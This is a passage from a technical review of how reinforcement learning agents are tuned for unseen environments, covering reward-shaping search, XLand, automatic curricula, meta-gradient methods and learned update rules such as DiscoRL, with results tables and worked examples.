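A tuner selects A if it uses the training score and B if it uses the validation score. B scores 7 points lower than A on Earth but 18 points higher in the test contexts. A's controller may rely on timing that works only on Earth.

The third set is necessary because the winning configuration's validation score tends to be too high, like the top score in a sweep. Testing on new gravities within the validation range shows only whether it works in more cases of the same kind, so testing whether it works under unfamiliar conditions requires gravities outside that range.

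### Rewards tuned on scaled physics

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Their method, GERS, leaves PPO's hyperparameters alone and tunes the reward:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

The vector φ lists the numbers the agent observes and outputs, on a common scale, and ν gives each a weight. For instance, a negative weight on a joint's speed would discourage fast movement. The altered reward applies only in training, so validation and test scores use the original.

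The agents trained only under default physics. For validation, Usaratniwart and colleagues made 25 environments by multiplying the robot's torso mass and the floor's friction by factors between 0.1 and 3 (for InvertedPendulum, mass and gravity). The tuner received only the returns from these environments. This restriction is realistic when someone can report a score but can't share data. The researchers give the example of an agent that looks for security holes, which trains in a sandbox and is then tested on a client's private network.

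The tuner was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. In each generation it proposed 60 reward functions, and a PPO agent trained for 81,920 steps with each. All 60 agents in the next generation started from the agent with the best validation score, and the process ran for up to 100 generations.

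Usaratniwart and colleagues compared GERS with ordinary PPO and with domain randomisation, which trains on randomly chosen contexts. Domain randomisation could train directly on the 25 validation environments as well as the default one. The table gives average returns over five trials in 100 new environments from the same range.

| Task | PPO, default physics | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
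| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

After correction for eight comparisons, none of the differences involving GERS was statistically significant, but with only five trials per method, none could have been. Five trials against five can fall into only 252 different rank orders, so a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. GERS reached that minimum against PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, which means that every GERS trial beat every PPO trial. This is decent evidence of a real improvement on those two tasks. The evidence is weaker on HalfCheetah and Ant.

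The cause of the improvement is less clear. A full GERS search trains 6,000 short runs and repeatedly keeps the agent with the best validation score, which could raise the test score even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose rerunning the method with a fixed reward. Two of their observations strengthen the concern. CMA-ES never converged on a particular reward function, probably because such short training runs rank the candidates unreliably. Ordinary PPO's test returns rose early in training but later stalled or became unstable, so using validation scores to pick an earlier checkpoint might have recovered part of the gap.

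GERS also needed far more training than domain randomisation, which did about as well overall. A full search takes about 490 million training steps after 30 million of pretraining, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. Someone who can train directly on the varied environments has little reason to use GERS.

Usaratniwart and colleagues also tested the agents on factors of up to 4.5, beyond the validation range. Returns stayed high on most tasks when one property went out of range and fell sharply when both did.

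### DeepMind's open-ended learning agents

A much larger system had already used validation scores to tune both ordinary hyperparameters and the choice of training tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D space of multiplayer games. Each task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of opponents or partners. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns one point for every time step in which its goal is met. The agent's inputs include its goal but not its reward.

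The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The validation set had 2,900 combinations, none of them too similar to the test set, and the training tasks excluded both.

Most XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn much from. So each agent trained on a proposed task only if ten trial episodes suggested that the agent rarely scored high, that it usually beat a random policy, and that the random policy scored poorly. Population-based training tuned the thresholds for these checks separately for each agent, along with the learning rate and one other hyperparameter of the learning algorithm.

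In the later stages, one agent in the population could replace another only if it at least matched the other's validation scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and beat it at one or more of them. An agent therefore could not win by excelling at half the games and failing the rest. Training went through five generations, and agents in each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

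After two generations, which used a special reward for exploration, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of test tasks, and its 10th-percentile score was 23%. The final agent reached 95% and 82% on the same measures. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for people, for example because they required making an opponent hold an object.

Earning some reward is a weak test, since one rewarded moment in a two-minute episode is enough. The percentages are relative to the best mixture of earlier trained agents rather than perfect play, so the median score could be 112%. On another 42 hand-designed tasks, including Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek, the agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

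Stooke and colleagues then removed parts of the method and trained for 20 billion steps. Without automatic task selection, the 10th-percentile score fell by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with a plain sweep of eight agents lowered it by about 20%. The choice of training tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than adjusting hyperparameters during training. The 20% drop can't be attributed to hyperparameters alone, because population-based training also copies good networks. The plots show the spread among agents within a population, not between repeated experiments, so both percentages are rough.

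Few groups could repeat this experiment, because each agent used eight of Google's TPU v3 chips and processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, 20 billion steps take over four and a half days. The test games were new but had the same controls, physics and vocabulary of goals as the training games, so the results don't show that the agents or the tuned values would be useful outside XLand.

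### Curricula as tuning of the training distribution

XLand's task selection is an example of unsupervised environment design, also known as an automatic curriculum. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the idea as giving environments adjustable parameters and adapting those parameters while the agent trains. If p_k is the distribution of training contexts (usually called levels in this literature) at stage k, and H is the record of how the agent has done so far, a curriculum is a rule C:

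$$p_{k+1} = C(p_k,\ H_{k+1})$$

Curriculum learning tunes the distribution of training levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomisation is the special case in which every level counts as equally useful, so the distribution never changes.

Many curricula aim for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. An impossible level has zero regret, so in theory the curriculum won't waste time on it. But the best possible return is usually unknown. PAIRED gets around this by training a second student, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains, and a teacher looks for levels where the second student beats the first. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores randomly generated levels and replays those with high scores. One common score is the positive value loss,

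$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max(\hat{A}_t,\ 0)$$

where Â is the advantage estimate from PPO. It is high when events turn out better than the value function predicted. ACCEL works like PLR but also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested what these scores measure, using a trained navigation agent and 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. PVL was only weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, and it often gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered. Another popular score did no better. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to poor value estimates, since the agent sees little of its surroundings.

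Sampling for Learnability (SFL) ranks levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and zero for levels it always or never solves. SFL beat the other curricula it was tested against in four domains. It has six hyperparameters, and although one set of defaults worked well across domains, the experiments used different values for each environment.

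*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that, even when regret is computed exactly, a curriculum may keep choosing the levels with the highest regret after the agent can no longer reduce it, although the agent could still improve on other levels.

PVL, learnability and regret are all calculated on the levels that the curriculum generates for training. The curriculum doesn't use the agent's performance on a separate validation set, so better performance in unseen contexts is a hoped-for side effect. Unusually, XLand used validation scores to tune the curriculum's thresholds.

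### Random sampling as a rival

Early papers on automatic curricula reported clear gains over random sampling. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) reimplemented the main methods and ran them on mazes with ten seeds and mostly equal amounts of experience. On held-out mazes, random sampling solved 69%, PLR and ACCEL each solved 72%, a stricter version of PLR solved 66%, and PAIRED solved 61%. In two earlier code libraries, random sampling had solved 55–62% and ACCEL 73–75%.

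Part of the change may come from how the software handles unfinished episodes. Coward and colleagues let each episode finish before drawing a new maze, as in standard RL, instead of switching mazes at fixed intervals and losing unfinished episodes. They did not test how much this contributed.

The range of training mazes mattered more than the choice between random sampling and PLR. When Coward and colleagues lowered the maximum number of walls in training mazes from 60 to 25, random sampling fell from 69% to 54% and PLR from 72% to 47%. The distribution that random sampling draws from is in effect another hyperparameter, so a curriculum that outperforms random sampling from a badly chosen distribution may not do so when the distribution is well chosen.

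Rutherford and colleagues also found that when four robots had to navigate together, SFL beat random sampling but PLR and ACCEL did not. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success on random levels, but SFL did better when each method was scored on its own worst levels. The researchers identified these from 10,000 solvable levels and then replayed them, so that bad luck in the first round would not distort the scores.

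Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, separated the effect of the range from that of adaptation. They compared 14 ways of choosing the terrain by training five simulated four-legged robots to walk on rough ground, with the same PPO hyperparameters for all and five seeds each. Two of the random methods made the terrain easier, one by always using gentle terrain and the other by shrinking the features of each terrain by a random factor. Terrain-CL, a standard curriculum in robotics, moves to harder terrain when at least half the attempts succeed and to easier terrain when the robots make little progress. The table gives success rates in per cent on types of terrain absent from all training, such as regular staircases and trenches.

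| Robot | Random, full difficulty | Random, mixed difficulty | Terrain-CL | ACCEL | Best of 11 adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Go1 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Barkour | 22.3 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 45.2 |
| Spot | 9.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 23.2 |

Mixing the difficulty improved random sampling on every robot. On all of them except Spot, this simple change added more than then switching from mixed random sampling to ACCEL. Adaptation still helped in some cases, notably on Barkour. The last column overstates its benefit, though, because the best method differs between robots and is known only after the test.

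The benchmark also contains a real case like the pendulum example. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, a variant of ACCEL solved 59.0% of levels with the Barkour robot, and SFL solved 31.1%. On the unfamiliar terrain, SFL solved 45.2% and the ACCEL variant solved 30.1%. For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on unfamiliar terrain. A developer who used the unfamiliar terrain to pick a curriculum would need another set of terrain to measure how good the choice was.

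### The learner's settings affect the comparison

Using one set of PPO hyperparameters for all 14 methods keeps a comparison simple, but it may favour curricula that suit those values. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) showed how much the learner can matter in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. They used Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks with hand-designed ones for testing. After two billion steps, agents trained with PLR earned higher returns than those trained with random sampling. But their weights kept growing, and on larger tasks their value function became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones.

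They then kept the curriculum rule and the amount of experience fixed and changed the learner in two ways. They capped the size of its weights, and they had the value function predict probabilities over a range of returns instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL and SFL, including on tasks outside the training set. On the largest tasks, capping the weights alone did about as well. Several other remedies from earlier research helped little.

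This doesn't completely separate the learner from the curriculum. PLR chooses levels based on the agent's errors, so an agent that learns differently also gets different levels. Still, a curriculum can look ineffective because the agent has become unable to use the levels the curriculum provides.

### Tuning or more varied training

All seven experimental studies (GERS, XLand, *JaxUED*, *No Regrets*, the quadruped benchmark, the Kinetix study and one on learned simulators) tested agents on contexts they had not trained on. Only GERS and XLand also had an outer loop that optimised a validation score, with a third set of contexts for the final test. The curricula in the other five followed scores from training levels.

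In *Imagined Autocurricula*, the study on learned simulators, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison between variety and selection. They cite DeepMind's XLand agents and its 2023 follow-up project on adapting to new tasks as quickly as people do, and argue that progress now depends on more diverse simulators. They trained a neural network to imitate seven Procgen games from recordings of 200 levels per game, trained agents entirely inside this imitation, and tested them on new levels of the real games.

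On Maze, agents scored 3.92 when every imagined episode had the same length, 4.62 when the length varied at random, and 5.41 when PLR chose which starting points and lengths to repeat. Random variation and PLR's selection thus contributed about equally to the gain. Over all seven games, selection raised the average score from 4.03 to 4.99, with three seeds per game. However, the random variation was only in episode length, and the imitation came from the same 200 levels in all three conditions.

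There is hardly any evidence on tuning hyperparameters in the narrow sense, such as the learning rate, for unseen contexts. None of the seven studies ran the same tuner twice, once on training scores and once on validation scores. A suitable experiment would make this comparison for agents trained in one context and for agents trained in many, with equal budgets and a common test set. If tuning on validation scores helped only the agents trained in one context, varied training would be a substitute for it. If it helped both groups, it would be worth combining with varied training.

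A German research project intends to work on this gap. Its description, DFG's *RoGeRL*, states that neither general and efficient methods for automated RL nor approaches for contextual RL exist yet. According to L3S's *Robust and General Reinforcement Learning via AutoML*, the project runs from 2025 to the end of 2028 under Marius Lindauer, with Theresa Eimer as project manager. One of its aims is a tuner that can prepare agents for several tasks in a single run.

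## Learned update rules tested in new environments

The tuners discussed so far search for good hyperparameter values for learning rules that people designed. Researchers have also had algorithms learn parts of the rule itself, and eventually nearly all of it, from the results of training. The best-known learned rule, DiscoRL, trains strong agents in games that were not used to discover it. Its users still have to choose a learning rate and a network, and later tests suggest that such choices can determine whether the rule works at all.

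### Differentiating through an update

Most update rules are differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in a hyperparameter would have changed the agent. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) calls this the key insight behind meta-gradients. Suppose the agent takes an ordinary training step on its weights θ, using a loss that depends on a hyperparameter η:

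$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta;\eta)$$

A second loss, the outer loss, then scores the new weights θ′. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to η is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{outer}}}{d\eta} = \left(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}L_{\text{outer}}(\theta'), \qquad \frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta} = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta;\eta)$$

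The factor ∂θ′/∂η measures how the updated weights change when η increases slightly. The other factor measures how the outer loss changes with those weights. Their product is the meta-gradient, and the tuner moves η a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose an agent values a state at 8, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state it values at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate rises to 8.2. Raising the discount factor by 0.01 would have raised the target by 0.1 and the new estimate by 0.01, so the first factor, the derivative of the new estimate with respect to the discount factor, is 1. If the outer loss is half the squared distance between the new estimate and a target computed with a discount factor of 0.99, that target is 10.9. The second factor, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the new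 estimate, is then 8.2 − 10.9 = −2.7. The product is also −2.7, which means a higher discount factor would reduce the outer loss, and a gradient descent step of size 0.001 raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9027. Somebody still had to choose the discount factor of 0.99 in the outer loss.

Meta-gradient methods work within one training run, without a population of agents. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used them to adjust the discount factor and a bootstrapping parameter λ on Atari. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such methods usually differentiate through a single agent update, although using several can work better. A single update captures only the immediate effect of a hyperparameter value, so meta-gradients can favor short-term gains for much the same reason that population-based training does.

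### STACX: an agent that tunes its own loss

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the method from two hyperparameters to about twenty. They started from IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm in which many machines collect experience for one learner. Its loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = g_v L_{\text{value}} + g_p L_{\text{policy}} + g_e L_{\text{entropy}}$$

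The agent tunes the three weights, the discount factor, λ, and a sixth value that controls the correction for slightly outdated data. In the full version, STACX, the network has two more heads that never choose actions but serve as extra training tasks. Each of these heads has its own six values.

On 57 Atari games, self-tuning and the extra heads together raised the median score from 243% to 364% of human performance. Scores kept improving as Zahavy and colleagues let the agent tune more of its hyperparameters. On simulated control tasks, the version without extra heads raised the mean score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000. All these experiments used three seeds.

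STACX's outer loss is IMPALA's loss with fixed hyperparameters, plus a penalty on changing the policy, so every value the agent tunes has a fixed counterpart in the outer loss. Zahavy and colleagues tested sensitivity to two of these fixed values, trying five discount factors and five value-loss weights on five games. STACX beat IMPALA in 72% of the comparisons for the discount factor and 80% for the weight. These win rates are mostly evidence that STACX scores higher, which the researchers had already shown. Better evidence of robustness comes from James Bond and Chopper Command, where low settings hurt both algorithms but hurt STACX less.

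When Zahavy and colleagues moved from Atari to the control tasks, they retuned the learning rate and the discount factor. They state that STACX still has some hyperparameters, but argue that it needs the same tuning as IMPALA because defaults work for the hyperparameters it adds.

The tuned values changed during training in ways nobody would have designed by hand, but this doesn't prove that the changes helped. Nobody replayed the schedules on new agents to check, as Chebykin and colleagues did with population-based training.

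### Learning a part of the algorithm

STACX can adjust a discount factor but can't replace discounting with another method. FRODO, the algorithm introduced in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, goes further by using a neural network to produce the targets from which the agent learns. FRODO trains this network during one agent's lifetime, so it has to train the network again for each new agent. To get a rule that new agents can reuse, researchers have to train it across many agents and then freeze it.

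*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) replaces the actor-critic update with a learned rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In ordinary actor-critic methods, the designers choose return as the quantity to predict. An LPG agent instead outputs a vector with no assigned meaning, and a recurrent network sets the targets for both this vector and the policy. Training this network therefore determines what the agent predicts as well as how it learns from those predictions. The paper trains LPG on small grid worlds and transfers it to Atari.

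Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces much less. PPO's clipped objective is the same as ρÂ minus a penalty called the drift,

$$D = \max\Big\{\big(\rho - \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\hat{A},\ 0\Big\}$$

PPO's clipping is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the objective when the policy changes too much. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, making an action 1.5 times as likely gives 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, the same as making it 1.2 times as likely. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) uses a small network to learn the penalty. The penalty can't be negative, and its value and gradient must both be zero where the policy has not changed. This removes the clip range as a hyperparameter and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged.

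*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) introduced OPEN, a learned replacement for the optimiser, which is the part that turns gradients into weight changes. Its inputs for each weight include the weight's current value, its gradient, averages of past gradients, how far training has progressed and how inactive the neuron is. It adds a little randomness to the updates to encourage exploration. The paper compares OPEN with Adam and earlier learned optimisers, and reports that it also works outside the range of environments used to train it. The gradients still come from PPO's loss, so the discount factor, GAE lambda and clip range still need to be set.

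### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL in *Nature*. Like LPG, it learns the targets for a policy and for predictions without assigned meanings, but on a far larger scale. An agent trained with DiscoRL has five outputs:

| Output | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | Observation | Probability of each action |
| Prediction y | Observation | None assigned |
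| Prediction z | Observation and action | None assigned |
| Action value q | Observation and action | Expected return |
| Auxiliary prediction p | Observation and action | A prediction of the policy |

A second network, the meta-network, is the learning rule. It takes a short stretch of experience, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any episode endings. It processes the stretch backwards, so the targets for one moment can depend on what happened later. It then produces a target for π, y and z at each moment, and the agent minimises

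$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat x,\, x_\theta)\Big]$$

Here x stands for each of the three outputs in turn and x̂ for its target. D measures the difference between two probability distributions, and L_aux trains q and p. Suppose an agent moves left or right with equal probability and the meta-network sets a target of 30% left and 70% right. One update shifts the policy part of the way to that target. How far it shifts depends on the agent's learning rate, which the meta-network does not choose.

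The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it gives useless targets. To improve it, Oh and colleagues trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The meta-gradient has the same form as before, except that η now stands for all the meta-network's weights and J is the agents' return:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

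The first factor is how the rule affects the agent's weights, found by backpropagating through 20 successive updates. The second is how those weights affect return. Twenty updates are a tiny part of an agent's lifetime, which lasted 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule gets no direct credit for effects that appear much later. The meta-network can use a longer past only through a recurrent memory that persists from one update to the next.

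*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the predictions often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the policy will soon be. Changing the predictions for later moments strongly changes the targets for earlier ones. The rule thus learned a form of bootstrapping, although its training did not specify one.

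### Results in games outside the discovery set

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then discovered a second, Disco103, on those games plus the ProcGen games and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. The table gives the results as reported in *Paper Notes*.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used for discovery; interquartile mean of 13.86 | Used for discovery; similar score |
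| ProcGen | New; beat published methods | Used for discovery; higher score |
| Crafter | New; competitive | New; human level |
| NetHack | New; third on a 2021 competition leaderboard | New; higher score |
| Sokoban | New | New; close to MuZero, the best method |

Disco57's Atari score, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, was higher than that of any published hand-designed rule. The rule was discovered on those same games, so its transfer has to be judged on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. The NetHack result is especially impressive because the agents had no specially shaped rewards or hand-made subtasks, and the game is very different from the Atari games.

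Oh and colleagues call this evaluation zero-shot, but a new agent was trained for each game. It started with random weights and learned from its own experience, and only the meta-network's weights stayed the same across games. A DiscoRL agent that has mastered one game is no better at another than a DQN agent would be, so the result concerns a general learning rule rather than a general policy.

Disco103's gains over Disco57 may come from its more varied environments, but it also had more agents (206 instead of 128) and nearly twice the compute (2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours instead of 1,024 for 64 hours). A third rule, discovered from simple grid worlds, did much worse on Atari than Disco57, which is better evidence that the environments matter.

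Disco57 also worked when the researchers changed the agents' network size, replay ratio and other hyperparameters, including for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery. It therefore does not depend on one exact configuration, but these tests do not establish whether it needs less tuning than PPO in the same new environments.

### Disco103 in other researchers' hands

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, which allowed others to test it. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used small tasks such as Catch, where a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Disco103 achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play when all rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. This was the widest range tested, so the true limits could be further apart. When Luo reset the rule's persistent memory to zero after every update, the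 usable range shrank to between 1 and 1,000. A2C scored almost nothing when rewards were multiplied by 1,000, unless it had an explicit normalisation step. At least on Catch, Disco103 seems to have learned to handle differences in reward scale, which are one known reason why hyperparameters fail to transfer.

The learning rate still affected both the final score and the speed of learning. On a larger version of Catch, an agent with a learning rate of 0.0003 reached a final score of 0.995, compared with 0.974 at a rate of 0.01, but it took almost four times as long to approach its final level. The better choice would depend on how much training time the user had.

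When Luo ran the agent on a full Atari game, Pong, all 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the network had stopped responding to a fixed set of test images. Pong was among the games used to discover Disco103, so unfamiliarity with the game can't explain the failure. Luo attributes the failure to the agent's configuration and did not use these runs to judge the rule.

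In one test, whether Disco103 outperformed DQN depended on the size of DQN's replay buffer. Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training on Catch. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN used its original buffer of 100,000 transitions, because that buffer still supplied experience from before the reversal. When Luo cut DQN's buffer to match Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and emptying the buffer at the reversal increased DQN's lead.

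*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on agents that had to cooperate with partners that were also learning. DeepMind had discovered the rule using single agents, so partners whose behaviour kept changing were a new difficulty. The paper mainly compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

Rising team scores were a poor measure of what an agent had learned. In a short navigation experiment, a Disco103 agent and its partner improved their team score by 1.07 points. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score fell to 0.12 points below its starting value. After training eight times as long, Disco103 was ahead of MAPPO with both the original partner and unfamiliar ones.

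In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, often because the agents got in each other's way. Agents trained with Disco103, a learned update rule, scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The systems also differed in their networks and use of replay, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference. Luo and Li tested nine combinations of learning rate and entropy setting in 432 runs and concluded that the overall pattern did not depend on these settings.

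How the partner learned also mattered, but the effect varied by task. In a flocking task where agents shelter each other from wind, Disco103 did well only if the partner trained on their shared experience. In long navigation runs, it completed more tasks with unfamiliar partners if its own partner had trained separately (56% against 46%).

### A rule learned from random games

DiscoRL's discovery used games that people had designed. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace these with games that were each built from a set of neural networks with random weights. The networks determined how actions changed the state and what earned reward. Gaspard kept only games in which Double DQN could beat simple fixed patterns of actions, picked sixteen of them, and ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on those.

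New agents trained with the finished update rule beat those trained with the untrained rule on all 26 test games. Four of these were random games that Gaspard had held out, and six were ordinary tasks. On the four held-out games, the finished rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table gives average returns for five agents per method after four million steps.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
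|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did worse than DQN on every task here, and its results were erratic. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard's discovery run used about 1/150 as much experience as it took to find Disco57, so a longer run might produce a better rule. With only one run, it is also unknown how often discovery from random games would succeed.

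The last four tasks are Atari games from Disco103's own discovery set, yet it barely beat the untrained rule on Breakout and lost to DQN on Space Invaders. Gaspard kept the games but changed almost everything else. The agents had a small network, a short training budget, and the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of images. All the learned rules used a learning rate of 0.01, and Gaspard acknowledges that an unsuitable learning rate or too small a network could limit a good rule's performance. Together with Luo's Pong runs, these results suggest that Disco103's success on a game depends partly on the agent and its hyperparameters.

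### Comparing ways to learn a rule

DiscoRL uses meta-gradients, but there are other ways to train a rule. Evolution strategies make many copies of the rule, add random noise ε to the weights φ of each, and train an agent with every copy. They then move the weights towards the noise that led to good results:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[F] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon\,F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

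Here F is usually the agent's final return, and σ is the size of the noise. Meta-gradients require cutting training into short windows. This method avoids that, but it requires many complete training runs.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches. The first, black-box learning, trains a neural network by evolution strategies or, for LPG, by meta-gradients. The second and third train a new network to imitate the learned rule, either at the same size or with layers half as wide. The fourth, symbolic distillation, searches for a formula that imitates the rule. In the fifth, a language model writes the algorithm as code and proposes new versions based on how well earlier ones performed.

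Most of the update rules were learned on either the simulated robot Ant or four simplified Atari games, then tested on other robots and games, as well as CartPole and a survival game. The results varied with the component being learned.

| Component | Best in the training environments | Best in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's drift function (LPO) | Network or its imitations | Language model |
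| Simple optimiser | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN without memory | Network or same-size imitation | Network or same-size imitation |
| OPEN with memory | Network | Language model |
| LPG | Not compared | Imitations |

The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, produced algorithms close to the hand-designed ones it started from, which probably explains why they transferred well. Its best version of OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. It could not make good use of OPEN's many inputs, and much of the code it proposed for OPEN did not run. Current models are far better at this kind of work, so o3-mini's failures are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

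The optimisers that the language model wrote have a learning rate, which Goldie and colleagues tuned separately for every environment, including the test environments. The learned networks have no such setting. The language model's optimisers therefore won partly because they had been adjusted to the test environments, which the researchers compare to taking a few trial runs there. A user who can run those trials may well prefer a readable algorithm with one setting to tune, but the results do not show which optimiser is better for a user who cannot.

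Each rule was learned only once because of the cost, so the 16 seeds behind each result do not measure how much the rules would vary between discovery runs.

### Language models as algorithm designers

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to evolve whole update rules and compares the results with PPO and SAC. Every method has the same two-layer policy network and the same optimiser, and the language model may change only the learning logic, so no rule can perform better because of a bigger network. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the rule, since one optimiser setting can suit some rules better than others.

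The rules in these studies came from a handful of training environments, and a system that designs algorithms can overfit to them just as a tuner can. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, which generates a wider variety of tasks for algorithm-designing agents across several areas of machine learning. In one RL task, the agent writes a loss function and a network architecture, and can run experiments on Ant and the game Freeway. DiscoGen then tests the result on two environments the agent was never told about, a robot arm task and a survival game.

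For an area with *m* replaceable modules, *d* datasets or environments and *b* variants of the code, the number of possible tasks is

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The factor of 6 comes from three goals and two kinds of starting code. The next factor counts the ways to choose which modules can be changed, at least one of which must be. The last factor counts the ways to assign each environment to development, testing or neither, with at least one for development and one for testing. Six modules, four environments and two variants already give 37,800 tasks, but this count overstates the variety because all the tasks recombine the same four environments.

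Algorithms in DiscoGen often did worse in the hidden test environments than in those used for development. Goldie and colleagues also automatically tuned the instructions given to the designing agent. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. This resembles Disco103's advantage over Disco57, except that here the process of designing algorithms generalises, rather than a learned update rule.

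The code agents start with can also matter. The same paper cites earlier work in which agents given a complete working program mostly adjusted its hyperparameters. DiscoGen can instead give agents an empty function.

### Where the hyperparameters go

Learning a rule removes some hyperparameters and leaves others with the user. It also creates new ones for whoever runs the outer loop.

| Method | Learned | Left to the user | New in the outer loop |
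|---|---|---|---|
| STACX | Discount factor, λ, loss weights | Learning rate, network | Fixed copies of the tuned values, their starting points, a second optimiser |
| LPO | Clipping | Learning rate, discount factor, GAE lambda | Noise size, training environments |
| OPEN | Optimiser | Discount factor, GAE lambda, clip range | Noise size, training environments |
| DiscoRL | Targets for policy and predictions | Learning rate, network, replay | Number of agents, their lifetimes, length of the backpropagation window, training environments |

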